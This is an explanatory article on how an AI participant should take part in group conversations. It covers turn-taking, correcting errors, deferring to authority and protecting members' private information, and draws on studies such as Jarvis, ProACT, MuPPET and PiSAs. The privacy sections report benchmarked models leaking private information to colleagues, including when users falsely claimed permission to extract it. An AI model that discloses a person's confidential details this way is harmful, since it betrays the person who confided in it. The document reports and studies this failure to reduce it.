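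Rudaz and colleagues analysed only a few excerpts closely, so their study shows how people do this but not how often. Voice systems that don't rely on silence to detect the end of a turn may also cause less trouble. Still, an AI can change how people talk to each other even when it says nothing. Silent gestures also exclude some people. Emma would have struggled to follow Guillaume's fingers, and so would a colleague who had joined by phone. Better microphones could make matters worse by picking up whispers that older ones missed. A group therefore needs a quick way to stop the AI from responding, such as a mute button, so its members can talk normally among themselves.

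### Answering one person or everyone

An AI can address an answer to one person and still let the rest of the group see it. If Ana asks what the room costs, the AI can reply to her by name in the shared chat. The others then know they needn't respond, and Ben can object if the price is out of date. If the answer affects everyone, such as news that Thursday is a public holiday, the AI should address the whole group, no matter who asked.

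The AI should be more sparing with names when it asks questions. "Ben, is there parking?" obliges Ben to answer, while "Does anyone know about parking?" lets him keep quiet. A name is sometimes welcome, though. When one participant told the Furhat robot that they loved fast roller coasters, it asked the other participant whether they liked them too. People often took such questions as inclusive if the robot also turned to look at the person it was now addressing, but were unsure whom it meant if it didn't.

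When Ana asks Ben a question, he has the right to answer first. The AI has practical reasons to respect that, since Ana may want more from Ben than a fact. If she asks him whether the budget is final, his "yes" commits him to it, and an AI that has found a spreadsheet labelled "final" can't make that commitment for him. If she asks him to check the room's size and the AI does it instead, it may be unclear whether Ben is still responsible for the booking.

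Sometimes Ana only wants to know when the library closes and doesn't care who tells her. Waiting does little harm then, because the AI can offer the answer as soon as Ben says he doesn't know. The AI could also show the closing time on Ben's screen and let him decide whether to use it, much as Guillaume used three fingers to offer Cédric an answer without taking the turn from ChatGPT.

### Private messages

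The best-known evidence in favour of private messages predates the current generation of chatbots. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) had 42 groups of three to six strangers write a slogan for a bake sale in a text chat. In some groups, a chatbot publicly or privately prompted whoever had written least, with a message that mentioned either that person or everyone. In others, it privately asked a more talkative member to bring the quiet one in, or only made a general remark about balanced participation.

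The private message to the individual did the most to get quiet members to contribute, and people found it less intrusive and less embarrassing than the public and group-wide versions. Do and colleagues had expected a private prompt to work less well if it singled someone out, since nobody else would know whether that person had responded. Asking a talkative member to invite the quiet one to contribute was also less embarrassing than prompting the quiet one in public. However, it means telling one member that another is not contributing enough, and the quiet member may think the invitation was the colleague's own idea.

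The study had six versions, with only about seven groups for each, and every group consisted of strangers doing one short task. More importantly, the prompts only asked people to say what they thought. The study therefore supports private encouragement, but provides little evidence about private advice on what the group should decide.

Later research gives a reason for caution about such advice. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, when pairs of people talked to an AI agent together, they questioned its contributions and discussed its biases, though they were more polite to it because their partner was watching. When they consulted it separately, they brought back only what they found relevant, but most were less critical of its personalised, affirming answers. The paper reports that the agent's influence went unnoticed in these separate consultations.

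Suppose the AI privately tells both Chloe and Dev that the library is noisy. If they each mention it, Ana and Ben will think that two colleagues noticed the problem independently, when both are repeating what the AI told them. If Ben found the library quiet last week, he can't dispute the AI's message because he hasn't seen it.

The review *Group Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a recurring trade-off between visibility and discretion in the design of these systems. One way to reduce it is to share a point with the group without revealing who made it. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) presents SecondVoice, a shared virtual figure that voices points people in the room have given it privately. This spares shy members the attention and still lets everyone hear the point and argue with it. But follow-up questions are harder to ask when nobody knows whose point it was.

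An AI can reasonably use private messages to encourage someone to speak, to help with a personal task, or to point out a mistake on a slide before its author presents it. Facts and arguments that bear on the group's decision should go to everyone, unless they are confidential. The group should know from the start that the AI sends private messages and what they are for, since members can't ask about messages they don't know exist.

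## How should an AI handle errors and misunderstandings in front of a group?

Suppose the four people planning the training day are about to choose the library, which holds 40. Ben says, "Thirty-eight people have signed up, so it'll do." The AI can see the sign-up sheet, which lists 52 names. The group needs to know this before deciding, but if the AI says so aloud, it also tells everyone that Ben is wrong.

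### Who notices and who repairs

People handle most errors and misunderstandings without openly correcting one another. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) reports this finding from a large collection of recordings. The paper uses the term "repair" rather than "correction" because people also repair talk that contains no mistake, for example when they search for a name.

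Either the speaker or a listener can notice a problem, and either can fix it. If Ana says "on Tuesday, I mean Wednesday", she does both. If Ben asks "Tuesday?" and Ana says "Wednesday, sorry", he notices the problem and she fixes it. If Ana can't think of the day and Ben supplies it, she notices the problem and he fixes it. Ben can also do both by saying "No, Wednesday", but listeners rarely do this.

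The order of turns gives the speaker the first chance to repair a problem, either during the turn or just after it. A listener's main chance comes in the next turn, and the speaker gets another in the turn after that. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a problem, and they often pause briefly before speaking, which gives the speaker extra time. When they do speak, they usually only indicate where the problem is. In one recording, Ken says "waiter" when he means "waitress". Al clearly knows this but only asks "Wait-er?", and Ken corrects himself.

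When listeners correct a speaker, they often soften the correction into a question or a joke, and the speaker may still hear it as disagreement. Schegloff and colleagues noticed an apparent exception when adults openly correct children, and perhaps anyone else who is still learning. An AI that keeps correcting a colleague in front of others therefore risks treating that colleague as a learner.

Listeners also let some errors pass. Jefferson (2007), in *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction*, describes a phone call in which Claire gets one of the days of Sara's own class wrong. Sara says "Mm hm", Claire corrects the day, and Sara says "Mm hm" again. According to Jefferson, people asked later why they didn't speak up typically say they knew what the other person meant. An AI can also let a slip pass if it misleads nobody, as long as the AI gets the detail right in any notes it takes.

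Ken knew the right word and needed only a nudge, but Ben may believe that 38 people have signed up. If so, he has no reason to check unless someone speaks up. Research offers less guidance on this kind of mistake. In *Correcting Others in Other-Initiated Other-Repair Sequences*, Bolden (2024) calls repair that a listener both starts and completes the least understood type.

### From "what?" to "you mean Tuesday?"

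Schegloff and colleagues rank the ways listeners can prompt a repair by how precisely each one locates the trouble. If Ana says, "Dev's manager is coming on Tuesday", her listeners could ask any of the following.

| Prompt | What it tells Ana |
|---|---|
| "What?" | There is a problem somewhere |
| "Who?" | The problem is the person |
| "Dev's what?" | The problem is the word after "Dev's" |
| "Tuesday?" | The listener heard "Tuesday" and wants to be sure of it |
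| "You mean Tuesday next week?" | The listener has a guess, and Ana need only say yes or no |

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues counted 2,053 requests for clarification in 48.5 hours of informal conversation, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The conversations were in 12 languages from eight families, including Argentine Sign Language. All 12 languages had open requests such as "Huh?", requests about a particular part of the speaker's turn, and guesses for the speaker to confirm.

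People generally chose the most specific prompt they could. An open prompt such as "Huh?" takes the least effort for the person asking, but it leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong. The estimated chance of an open prompt was 39 per cent in good conditions and 78 per cent with noise. If an open prompt didn't solve the problem, the next one was usually more specific. The prompt and its answer together were on average no longer than the turn they repaired.

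These figures cover trouble with hearing and understanding among families and friends, not how often people catch false facts. They do suggest that an AI should ask only about the part it missed. "Which day, Ana?" takes less of the group's time than asking her to repeat everything. Guessing the day is quicker still, but a busy person may say "yeah" to a wrong guess, so the AI should repeat the day before it books anything.

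### When a third person steps in

In a group, somebody other than the speaker can explain what the speaker meant. Greer (2015), in *Appealing to a Broker*, recorded Shin, a Japanese student, at dinner with an American host family. The mother asks whether people at Japanese baseball games eat the same food as Americans. Shin says yes, and she rephrases the question, apparently because she doubts he has understood it. Shin turns to the father, who breaks the question into shorter pieces, and Shin then answers no. The father's help keeps Shin in the conversation and still lets him answer for himself.

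This kind of help can also push the original speaker aside. Egbert (1997), in *Some interactional achievements of other-initiated repair in multi-person conversation*, found that when a third person answers a request for clarification before the original speaker can, the others treat this as inappropriate unless there is an apparent reason for it. Bolden (2018), in *Speaking 'out of turn'*, studied people who answered such requests when they were meant for someone else and the people answering had no special claim to know. Their answers often corrected the person who had asked, which also exposed that person's mistake.

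If Dev is sitting beside Chloe when she asks the AI what he meant, the AI should normally pass the question to him, because answering it would leave him out of a discussion of his own words. If Dev is struggling with the language, the AI can offer a short paraphrase and ask him whether it is right.

Egbert also found that a second person who joins in prompting a repair briefly sides with the first. If Chloe asks Ben "Thirty-eight?" and the AI immediately asks the same thing, Ben faces two doubters. The AI should stay quiet and let Ben answer Chloe.

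### Four ways to respond to Ben

The AI can wait a turn or two, since Ben may remember that more people signed up yesterday, or Chloe may have seen the sheet. A short delay does almost no harm while the group is still comparing rooms. It also keeps the AI from correcting something Ben was about to explain, such as 14 cancellations that nobody has entered.

The AI can **ask a question**, such as "Does the thirty-eight include this week's sign-ups?" This directs Ben to the likely problem and lets him fix it. If he knows about cancellations, he can say so, and nobody has been wrong in public. But he may say yes without checking, and the AI shouldn't pretend to be ignorant. If he says yes, it should mention the 52 names.

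An AI can correct an error openly. If Ben gives the wrong number of sign-ups, it can say, "The sign-up sheet lists 52 names." This is quick and hard to miss, describes the sheet rather than Ben, and shows the others where to check. Everyone will still see that Ben was wrong, which may matter more to him if his director is in the room.

The AI could **correct the mistake later in writing**. A message in the group chat after the meeting interrupts nobody, but Ana may have booked the library by then, and some members may not read it. A written correction also lasts longer than a spoken one, so it should give the right number without saying who got it wrong. A private message to Ben would embarrass him less, but the others would have to rely on him to pass it on.

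The choice depends on how sure the AI is and how much harm the error could do. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that Ben is wrong, and that booking too small a room would do the group 10 units of harm. An open correction does 2 units of harm through embarrassment if the AI is right, and 6 through confusion and unfairness to Ben if it is wrong. Its expected harm is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, assuming the group acts on the correction when it is right.

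Asking a question does 1 unit of harm whether Ben is right or wrong. Suppose that when he is wrong, one time in five he says yes without checking and the AI leaves it there. The expected harm from asking is then 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.6, slightly less than from correcting him. The expected harm from saying nothing is 8 if nobody else catches the error. If the AI is 95 per cent sure, correcting him openly becomes less harmful than asking, at 2.2 against 2.9. Correcting is also less harmful if the AI is only 80 per cent sure but the wrong room would do 30 units of harm, at 2.8 against 5.8.

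The AI should usually let Ben correct himself, but it should step in when the group is about to act on his error, the action would be hard to undo, and he is unlikely to correct himself in time. If Ana is about to pay the library a nonrefundable deposit, the AI should speak at once, even if it has to interrupt. It has even more reason to interrupt if Ben wrongly says that nobody has a food allergy while Chloe is ordering lunch. When the AI is unsure and the stakes are high, it can ask the group to pause by saying, "Before you pay, can we check the number?" A short delay does little harm even if Ben turns out to be right.

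### An agent that waits, then corrects

Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, built a speech agent that combines waiting with open correction. Jarvis joins a Zoom call as a visible participant and relies on a document that the group has given it, such as a research paper. It works as follows:

1. After each turn, a language model judges whether the speakers have misstated a fact in the document, need one that nobody has supplied, or have credited the document with something it doesn't contain.
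2. In parallel, the model checks whether the speakers have fixed any earlier problem. Returning to the topic isn't enough, because somebody must have stated the right fact.
3. If Jarvis detects the same problem twice and nobody has fixed it, it prepares a reply. A correction has at most 25 words and must rest on a sentence in the document.
4. Jarvis waits for two seconds of silence before it speaks, and stops if someone talks over it for half a second.

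Oh and colleagues tested these decisions on invented discussions of 180 research papers, each with 24 planted events.

| Planted event | Number | What Jarvis did |
|---|---|---|
| A question nobody answers | 1,800 | Spoke in 91% of cases |
| A false claim nobody corrects | 720 | Spoke in 77% |
| A false claim the speakers correct | 720 | Stayed silent after the correction in 97% |
| A question a speaker answers | 720 | Stayed silent in 97% |
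| A question the paper can't answer | 360 | Invented an answer in 2.5% |

When Jarvis addressed an open question or a false claim, its response was at least partly right more than 95 per cent of the time. Most of the false claims it missed were facts from a different paper, which it could detect only by their absence from its own paper.

Waiting made a large difference. Without the delay and the check for self-correction, Jarvis spoke before the speakers could correct themselves in 80 per cent of those cases. However, the invented speakers always corrected themselves two turns after the error, and real people's timing is less regular.

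In a live study, 23 people discussed a paper in groups of two or three, with a researcher who slipped in false statements. The transcripts contained 116 errors, including the participants' own mistakes. The AI, Jarvis, prepared a response to 71, people corrected 14 first, and 31 went uncorrected. This suggests that an AI that only waits for people to correct errors will leave many uncorrected. People might have corrected more than 14 without Jarvis, though, because it usually acted within two turns and may have responded before slower participants could.

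Jarvis prepared 164 contributions about errors and open questions. Of these, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right, and one was wrong, though Jarvis never spoke it. This accuracy depends on having an agreed document to check against, and a sign-up sheet that people forget to update is a weaker basis for correcting anyone.

In some parts of each session, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and spoke only when the researcher gave permission. Ten participants preferred this, five preferred it to speak directly, and eight said it depended. Participants always experienced direct speech first, so familiarity may have influenced their answers. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits exceeded 50 seconds, which is too long for an urgent warning.

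While Jarvis waited, people sometimes read its pending answer on the screen and stated the fact themselves. Oh and colleagues count the resulting repetition as a drawback of the delay. But when a raised hand leads someone in the group to make the correction, it works much like Al's "Wait-er?", and Jarvis could then lower its hand.

One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected "over and over". Participants knew that the discussion would contain deliberate errors, and most of the errors were the researcher's, so the study probably understates how embarrassing it is to have one's own mistakes corrected, for example in front of a manager.

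Jarvis also measures how long a problem has lasted, but not how much harm it could do, so it treats a wrong page count like a wrong safety limit. People shouldn't take its silence as confirmation, because if a group gets used to an AI that catches most errors, the errors it misses may seem more trustworthy than before.

### Trouble that no document can settle

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed to detect eight kinds of breakdown that can happen without a false statement: conflict, uncertainty, vague plans, forgotten constraints, drift from the goal, repetition without progress, unbalanced participation, and risky commitments. After each message, the agent decides whether one of these needs attention and whether the group is already dealing with it. If it should speak, it follows a short written routine for that problem, such as reminding everyone of a budget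 limit they agreed on earlier.

Yang and colleagues tested ProACT at 3,244 points in conversations. About three-quarters came from real software discussions and meetings, and the rest were synthetic. Half were labelled as calling for a contribution and half as calling for silence. Language models assigned most of the labels, and humans reviewed the doubtful cases. Another language model judged the agent's decisions. ProACT scored better with each of five underlying models than the same model did as an ordinary chatbot. The largest gain was with Kimi K2.5, whose share of appropriate decisions rose from 22 to 87 per cent.

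An ordinary chatbot is an easy baseline to beat, because it is built to answer every message. With GPT-5.4, ProACT still spoke at 39 per cent of the points labelled for silence, and the reported figures imply that it stayed silent at about 28 per cent of the points labelled for speaking. Its decisions matched the labels about two-thirds of the time, but the judge also accepted many that contradicted them.

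This disagreement arises partly because these breakdowns are often matters of judgment. Anyone can check whether a paper reports 200 participants, but one member may think the group is arguing in circles while another thinks it is carefully reconsidering a point. For most of these breakdowns, an AI has more reason to ask a question than to say that something has gone wrong. Asking "Did you want to stay within the £500 from last week?" lets the group reply that the limit has changed.

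### When the AI is wrong

An AI participant's own mistakes often begin with mishearing. Oh and colleagues report that speech recognition can fail on names and numbers, the details that corrections depend on. Before correcting someone over a number, the AI should consider whether it heard "fifty" when the person said "fifteen". Asking "Did you say fifty?" settles this without accusing anyone.

People notice many misunderstandings only when they hear the reply, as the host mother did when Shin said yes. Schegloff, in *Repair after Next Turn* (1992), describes the repair that follows as the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides. An AI can strengthen this defence by including what it understood in its answer. If Ana asks whether the library is free on Wednesday and the AI hears "Thursday", replying "The library is free on Thursday" instead of "It's free"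 lets anyone at the table catch the mistake.

Crediting a remark to the wrong person can do more lasting harm. If the notes say that Dev opposed the library when it was Chloe, colleagues may hold Dev to a view he never expressed, and there is no record that Chloe objected. Jarvis received a separate audio stream from each device, but its transcript still shows two participants who shared a microphone as one speaker. When an AI isn't sure who spoke, it can write "someone objected to the noise" or ask before naming anyone.

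The preference for self-correction protects Ben's standing in the group, but the AI has no standing to lose, so people should feel free to correct it bluntly. It should then recheck its source rather than give in just to please them, and tell the group what it found.

A correction has to reach everyone who received the mistake. If the AI gives a group the wrong price and Ana points this out privately, apologizing only to her leaves the rest of the group with the wrong figure. The AI should correct itself where it made the error and also write to anyone who has since left. Silently editing an old message isn't enough, because people who have already read it won't look again. The AI should also correct the notes and any summary based on them.

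A correction should name both the wrong version and the right one. Schegloff and colleagues quote a speaker who mentions a shop's terra cotta floors and then adds, "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." An AI could likewise say, "The room costs £300, not £200 as I said earlier," so that a colleague who was half listening knows which figure to discard. One clear correction is normally enough, though in the live study Jarvis sometimes prepared several responses to a single wrong statement.

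## When should an AI defer, and to whom?

Suppose an AI has told a group planning a training day that 52 people have signed up and the library holds 40. Ben, who has just phoned the library, says the staff can open a side room. Ana, who manages the budget, says she would rather book a hotel. The AI has reason to defer to Ben because he knows something it doesn't, and to Ana because she, unlike the AI, has a right to decide.

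Letting someone speak first is different from deferring to their judgment or decision. An AI can let one participant speak first and still disagree with him afterwards, or correct another participant's figures and then book the hotel she chose.

### Who knows and who decides

In *Epistemics in Action* (2012), the sociologist John Heritage argued that people constantly keep track of who has better access to what they are discussing. Conversation analysts use the term "epistemic authority" for a recognised claim to know best. It affects whether people hear a sentence as a question or as news. If Ben made the phone call and Ana says to him, "So they'll open the side room", he will treat it as a question and confirm it. If he says the same words to her, he is giving her news.

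An AI should defer to people about their own experiences, plans and feelings, and about what somebody told them. If the AI has read one review that calls a library noisy, and a participant has spent a day there, it can ask them whether they found it noisy. If it told them that the library is noisy, it would be claiming more than it knows.

But a person has epistemic authority when others treat them as knowing best, and that person can still be wrong. Ben is the authority on what the staff told him, though not on whether they were right. If the library's website lists the side room as closed for repairs, the AI can say so and ask whether the staff mentioned it. It should also name the website as its source, because the others know about Ben's call but can't see how the AI would know about the repairs.

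Deontic authority is the right to determine what happens next. Melisa Stevanovic and Anssi Peräkylä described it in *Deontic Authority in Interaction* (2012), using recordings of Finnish pastors and cantors planning church events together. Someone with the right to decide alone can announce a plan, while someone who shares that right has to propose it and wait for the others to agree. This right usually covers only some topics. If Chloe is organising the food, Ana may be able to announce the budget but only propose a menu.

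The wording of a suggestion shows how much of this right the speaker is claiming.

| Wording | What the speaker claims | When it suits an AI |
|---|---|---|
| "We're using the library." | The decision is made, and I may announce it | When reporting a decision that the right people have made |
| "We should use the library." | I have a say, and this is the right choice | Rarely, since it won't attend or pay |
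| "Could we use the library?" | I have a say, but I need your agreement | When it needs permission to do something, such as hold a booking |
| "The library is an option." | I know of a possibility, and you decide | Usually, if it also mentions the other serious options |

Calling something "an option" isn't neutral, because an option the AI mentions has an advantage over one it leaves out. Listeners also interpret words according to who is speaking. When a director asks "Could we use the library?", the staff may hear an order, and a group that thinks the AI is always right may hear "an option" as a recommendation.

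An AI can also make a decision for the group while appearing only to state a fact. If it says "The library is too small", it has ruled the library out. If it says "The library holds 40 and 52 people have signed up", Ana can consider running the day twice. The AI should give a recommendation if the group asks for one, and present it as advice. It shouldn't soften an urgent warning, such as "Please don't pay yet", to sound modest.

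### Whose instructions count

AI companies publish rules about their models' principals, the people and organisations whose instructions a model is meant to give weight to. These rules work well for one user but less well for a group.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. The company's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then those from users. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. This makes sense when one person has changed their mind, but if everyone in a group chat counts as a user, whoever spoke last gets their way. If Ana told the AI to book the library and Dev then told it not to, Ana could override him by repeating her request.

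Another rule in the same document favours whoever spoke first. Once the AI has agreed on the scope of a task, only "the original user or developer" can approve a change to that scope. If Ana asked the AI to compare three rooms, Dev couldn't add a hotel to the list without her approval. Neither rule depends on whether Ana or Dev is in charge of finding a room.

Whose instructions count can also depend on how the software formats the chat. OpenAI gives no authority to instructions inside quoted text unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If an app passes Dev's message to the model as a user message, it counts as an instruction, but if the app quotes it inside Ana's message, it is only information. A developer can settle this by telling the model who decides what, because developers outrank users.

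OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier version and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Under one new passage, the model may help a user reflect, but must not treat a decision it predicts the user will make as already made. The same caution is useful in a group, where an AI that expects everyone to agree on the library still has to wait until they do.

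The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model to consider the likely preferences of third parties, who give it no instructions, and to avoid disrupting non-users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version includes care for those affected by the model's actions and respect for relevant social norms.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals with several users more directly. Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. An operator can tell Claude how much authority each user has, so one user may be in charge of a project's design while another controls its resources. This fits the way deontic authority varies by topic. Anthropic compares this arrangement to the norms of complex human organisations, but the comparison doesn't settle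 what Claude should do when two users with equal authority disagree and the operator has given no guidance. Claude should be honest and considerate towards people who are not its principals without representing their interests, for example when it negotiates with them on a user's behalf.

An OpenClaw agent usually belongs to one person, even when it joins a group. Under the instruction template that comes with the software, the agent is a participant in the group, not its owner's voice or proxy. If Ana owns the agent, it shouldn't agree to a date on her behalf just because it can read her calendar. But Ana still controls its settings, so the others should know that it is hers and not count its support for her view as a second opinion.

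### A request for brevity and a request for evidence

Suppose Ana invited the AI to a ten-minute discussion that Ben is chairing. She asks it to keep things short, and Chloe agrees. Dev then asks it for the case against the library. The AI could follow one of several rules.

The AI could *obey the inviter*. Ana may be paying for it, and she may have to answer for what it does. But inviting an AI can take a single click, which is a poor reason to let Ana control what Dev can find out. If everyone knew an AI obeyed whoever brought it, each member would also have a reason to bring their own.

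*Obeying the chair* is more reasonable, since a chair already controls turns and time. As chair, Ben can tell the AI to wait or to answer in one sentence. But that doesn't give him the right to withhold evidence from Dev, and a chair who favours the library could use this rule to keep objections out. The rule also offers no guidance in the many group chats that have no chair.

The AI could *follow the majority*, which prefers a short discussion. Voting is a fair way to choose a room everyone will use, but a worse way to decide whether one member gets an answer, because most of the group by definition isn't asking for opposing evidence. The AI would also have to guess what silent members want or hold a poll, which could take longer than answering Dev.

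Finally, it could *serve each member within limits*. It could tell Dev, "The main problem is that 52 people have signed up and it holds 40", and post the other objections in the chat. This keeps the discussion short for Ana and still gives Dev his evidence. The limits are that no member can use the AI to keep relevant information from the others or to take up an unlimited amount of the others' time.

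Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe such choices mathematically. The AI picks the action a with the highest value of

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where U is how good the action is for each member and w is how much that member's interests count. The AI may only consider actions that break no firm rule, such as a rule about who may see a file. The following values are invented, and compare two possible answers with giving Dev no answer.

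| Answer | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes of objections | −3 | −1 | −1 | +6 | +1 |
| One sentence, with the rest in the chat | −1 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +4 |

If everyone counts equally, the short answer is best. Silence is best only if Ana's interests count more than five times as much as each other member's. Always obeying the inviter gives the others no weight at all. A real AI can't measure these values precisely, but it can often look for an answer that gives one person most of what they want while taking little from the rest.

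An AI that tries to serve everyone can take up too much time. In a group of twelve, one 40-second answer for each member would fill eight minutes of a ten-minute conversation, so the AI also has to limit its total speaking time. Some requests are also incompatible. If Ana says "Book it" and Dev says "Don't", the AI can't follow both instructions. It should wait, say that it has received both, and ask whoever is entitled to decide. If nobody knows who that is, the group has to settle it.

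### Can models follow a hierarchy?

Models don't always follow a group's ranking, even when the group has settled who outranks whom. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated workplaces where each user had a role and an authority level. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The AI had to choose which instructions to accept and then carry them out.

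Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at choosing whom to defer to, scoring 97.3 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 74.4. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 86 to 62 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring gave no credit for answers in the wrong format, so some of these failures may have little to do with judging authority.

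The models may struggle partly because of how chat software represents people. The interfaces in the study had a single role for all users, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages under that role and label them with names. Yang and colleagues also point out that developers usually train models to satisfy one person at a time.

In this test, the correct answer was to follow the person with more authority unless a wider goal such as security required otherwise. That rule would be a bad one for Dev's question if he were the most junior person in the room. Yang and colleagues call the fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They say an AI should determine who has authority from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest its decisions.

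Some developers nonetheless rank an agent's users by authority. *Harness-MU* (2026) presents a framework in which every user of a shared agent has an unchangeable profile that includes an authority level, and the agent gives more weight to the wishes of people with higher levels. This makes the agent's deference predictable and easy to check. But a single level can't represent a group in which Ana decides on the budget and Chloe on the food. And because the profiles can't change, the agent can't take account of Ana handing the budget to Ben while she is on holiday.

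### What one member told it in private

Suppose Chloe has told the AI in a private chat that she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday afternoon. Ana then asks the group whether Tuesday would work. The AI knows that it won't, and why.

The usual standard here is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting where the person first shared it. Chloe told the AI about the appointment so that it could manage her calendar, which doesn't entitle it to tell her colleagues. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports that OpenAI has adopted this principle for its models. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The model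 should also not mention something "merely because it is available".

Following this principle is harder in a group because the AI has to judge whether each fact is suitable for each listener. Three private facts and four listeners require twelve judgments, and wrongly judging one fact suitable for one listener is enough to cause a leak.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail at this. Its benchmark has 562 invented workplace chats in which an AI assistant acts for one member of a team of 20. The assistant has notes on that person's earlier conversations, which mix private matters such as health with useful facts about their availability. Each chat ends with a reasonable question from a colleague. GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 49 per cent of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 per cent. The smaller models, which organisations often run on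 their own computers to protect sensitive data, did so in 58 to 69 per cent.

The researchers also compared group conversations with private ones, this time telling the models who should not receive the information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14 per cent of the private conversations and 27 per cent of the group ones. Six of the seven models leaked more in the group conversations.

Strict privacy instructions reduced the leaks to about 9 per cent for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they also made the answers less useful. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that took account of the person's needs fell from 82 to 66 per cent. Instructions to reason about privacy step by step worked better for Gemini, cutting its leaks to 18 per cent while hardly affecting its usefulness.

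These rates may overstate the harm, because the benchmark counts any disclosure of the private information as a leak, and some people wouldn't mind. Still, the failures aren't all due to ignorance. When Ruzzetti and colleagues questioned the models separately, the smaller Llama models often lost track of who was in the chat. The strongest models made fewer such mistakes, and they often answered correctly about who should know what but leaked the information anyway.

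An AI can also get worse at protecting private information as a conversation goes on. In another test by Yang and colleagues, users tried to get protected information out of an AI, sometimes by falsely claiming permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol had an overall privacy score of 99.9, but scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helping, so an AI can protect information and still share it with people who are entitled to it.

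### Keeping secrets out of the room

A more reliable protection is to keep private information away from the AI while it is in the group. OpenAI did this when it switched off ChatGPT's personal memory in group chats. ChatGPT would not create new memories from those chats either, according to the announcement quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2025), so the group's conversation would not turn up later in someone's private chats. Under OpenClaw's template, an agent should similarly load its long-term notes about its owner only in direct conversations with that person.

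This matters more because people may not know what an AI remembers about them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96 per cent of the entries without the user asking, and 35 per cent of the users had entries containing health information. Chloe can't ask an AI not to mention something she doesn't know it has stored.

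The disadvantage of withholding private information from the AI is that it can't use that information to help, even discreetly. If it can't see Chloe's calendar, it may recommend meeting on Tuesday, when she is busy. A compromise is to give the AI only the information it needs. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is unavailable from ten to eleven because of a medical appointment. Whoever schedules the meeting needs to know the time but not the reason.

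*PiSAs* uses 265 invented workplace scenarios to test AI systems that teams share. It separates whether a fact is relevant to the task from whether a particular user may see it. Giving the systems a memory helped them use only suitable facts for each task, but also exposed more information to the wrong users. The systems were more likely to pass on an unsuitable fact if it looked relevant to the task than if it was clearly unrelated. Chloe's appointment is an unsuitable fact that looks relevant, because it explains why Tuesday won't work.

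People don't fully agree on who should be able to see a given fact. The people Gupta and colleagues asked to check this agreed with the benchmark in about 81 per cent of cases. When the AI is unsure, it can privately ask the person concerned before saying anything to the group.

In Chloe's case, the AI should let her answer Ana herself. If Ana asks the AI directly whether Chloe is free, it must not say yes, and "I can't discuss what Chloe told me" would reveal that there is something to discuss. It is better to give everyone the same answer, such as "Please ask Chloe", whether or not the AI knows anything, because if it refused only when it had a secret, people would soon learn what a refusal meant.

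Confidentiality is hardest to justify when the secret affects the group's decision. Suppose Ben has told the AI privately that nobody has approved the budget, and Ana is about to pay the deposit. The AI should urge Ben to tell her. If he doesn't, it can ask the group, "Has someone approved the budget?", which is a sensible question before any payment. The question may make Ben uncomfortable, and Ana may guess where it came from, but it gives him another chance to speak and doesn't repeat what he said. If he then says the budget is approved, the AI shouldn't make the payment or confirm his claim. Before members confide in it, the AI should tell them that it won't help them mislead the others.

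## Does an AI participant dominate the group?

Dominance of the conversation and dominance of the outcome need separate measures, because an AI can do most of the talking while leaving every decision to the right person, or say little and have the group adopt nearly all of it. An AI dominates the outcome if the group's decision moves further towards what the AI said than its information and arguments justify.

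In recent experiments, AI participants have tended to write longer messages than people. Their influence on groups' conclusions has varied much more, and some discussions improved when an AI joined.

### Measuring talk and influence

The simplest measure of talk compares each participant's share with an equal share, which is 1/n in a group of n. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) plots speaking times in this way. Suppose Ana and the AI each take 30 of the 100 turns in the training-day discussion, Ben takes 20, Chloe 15 and Dev 5. An equal share among five participants is 20 per cent, so the AI has 1.5 times an equal share and Dev has a quarter of one.

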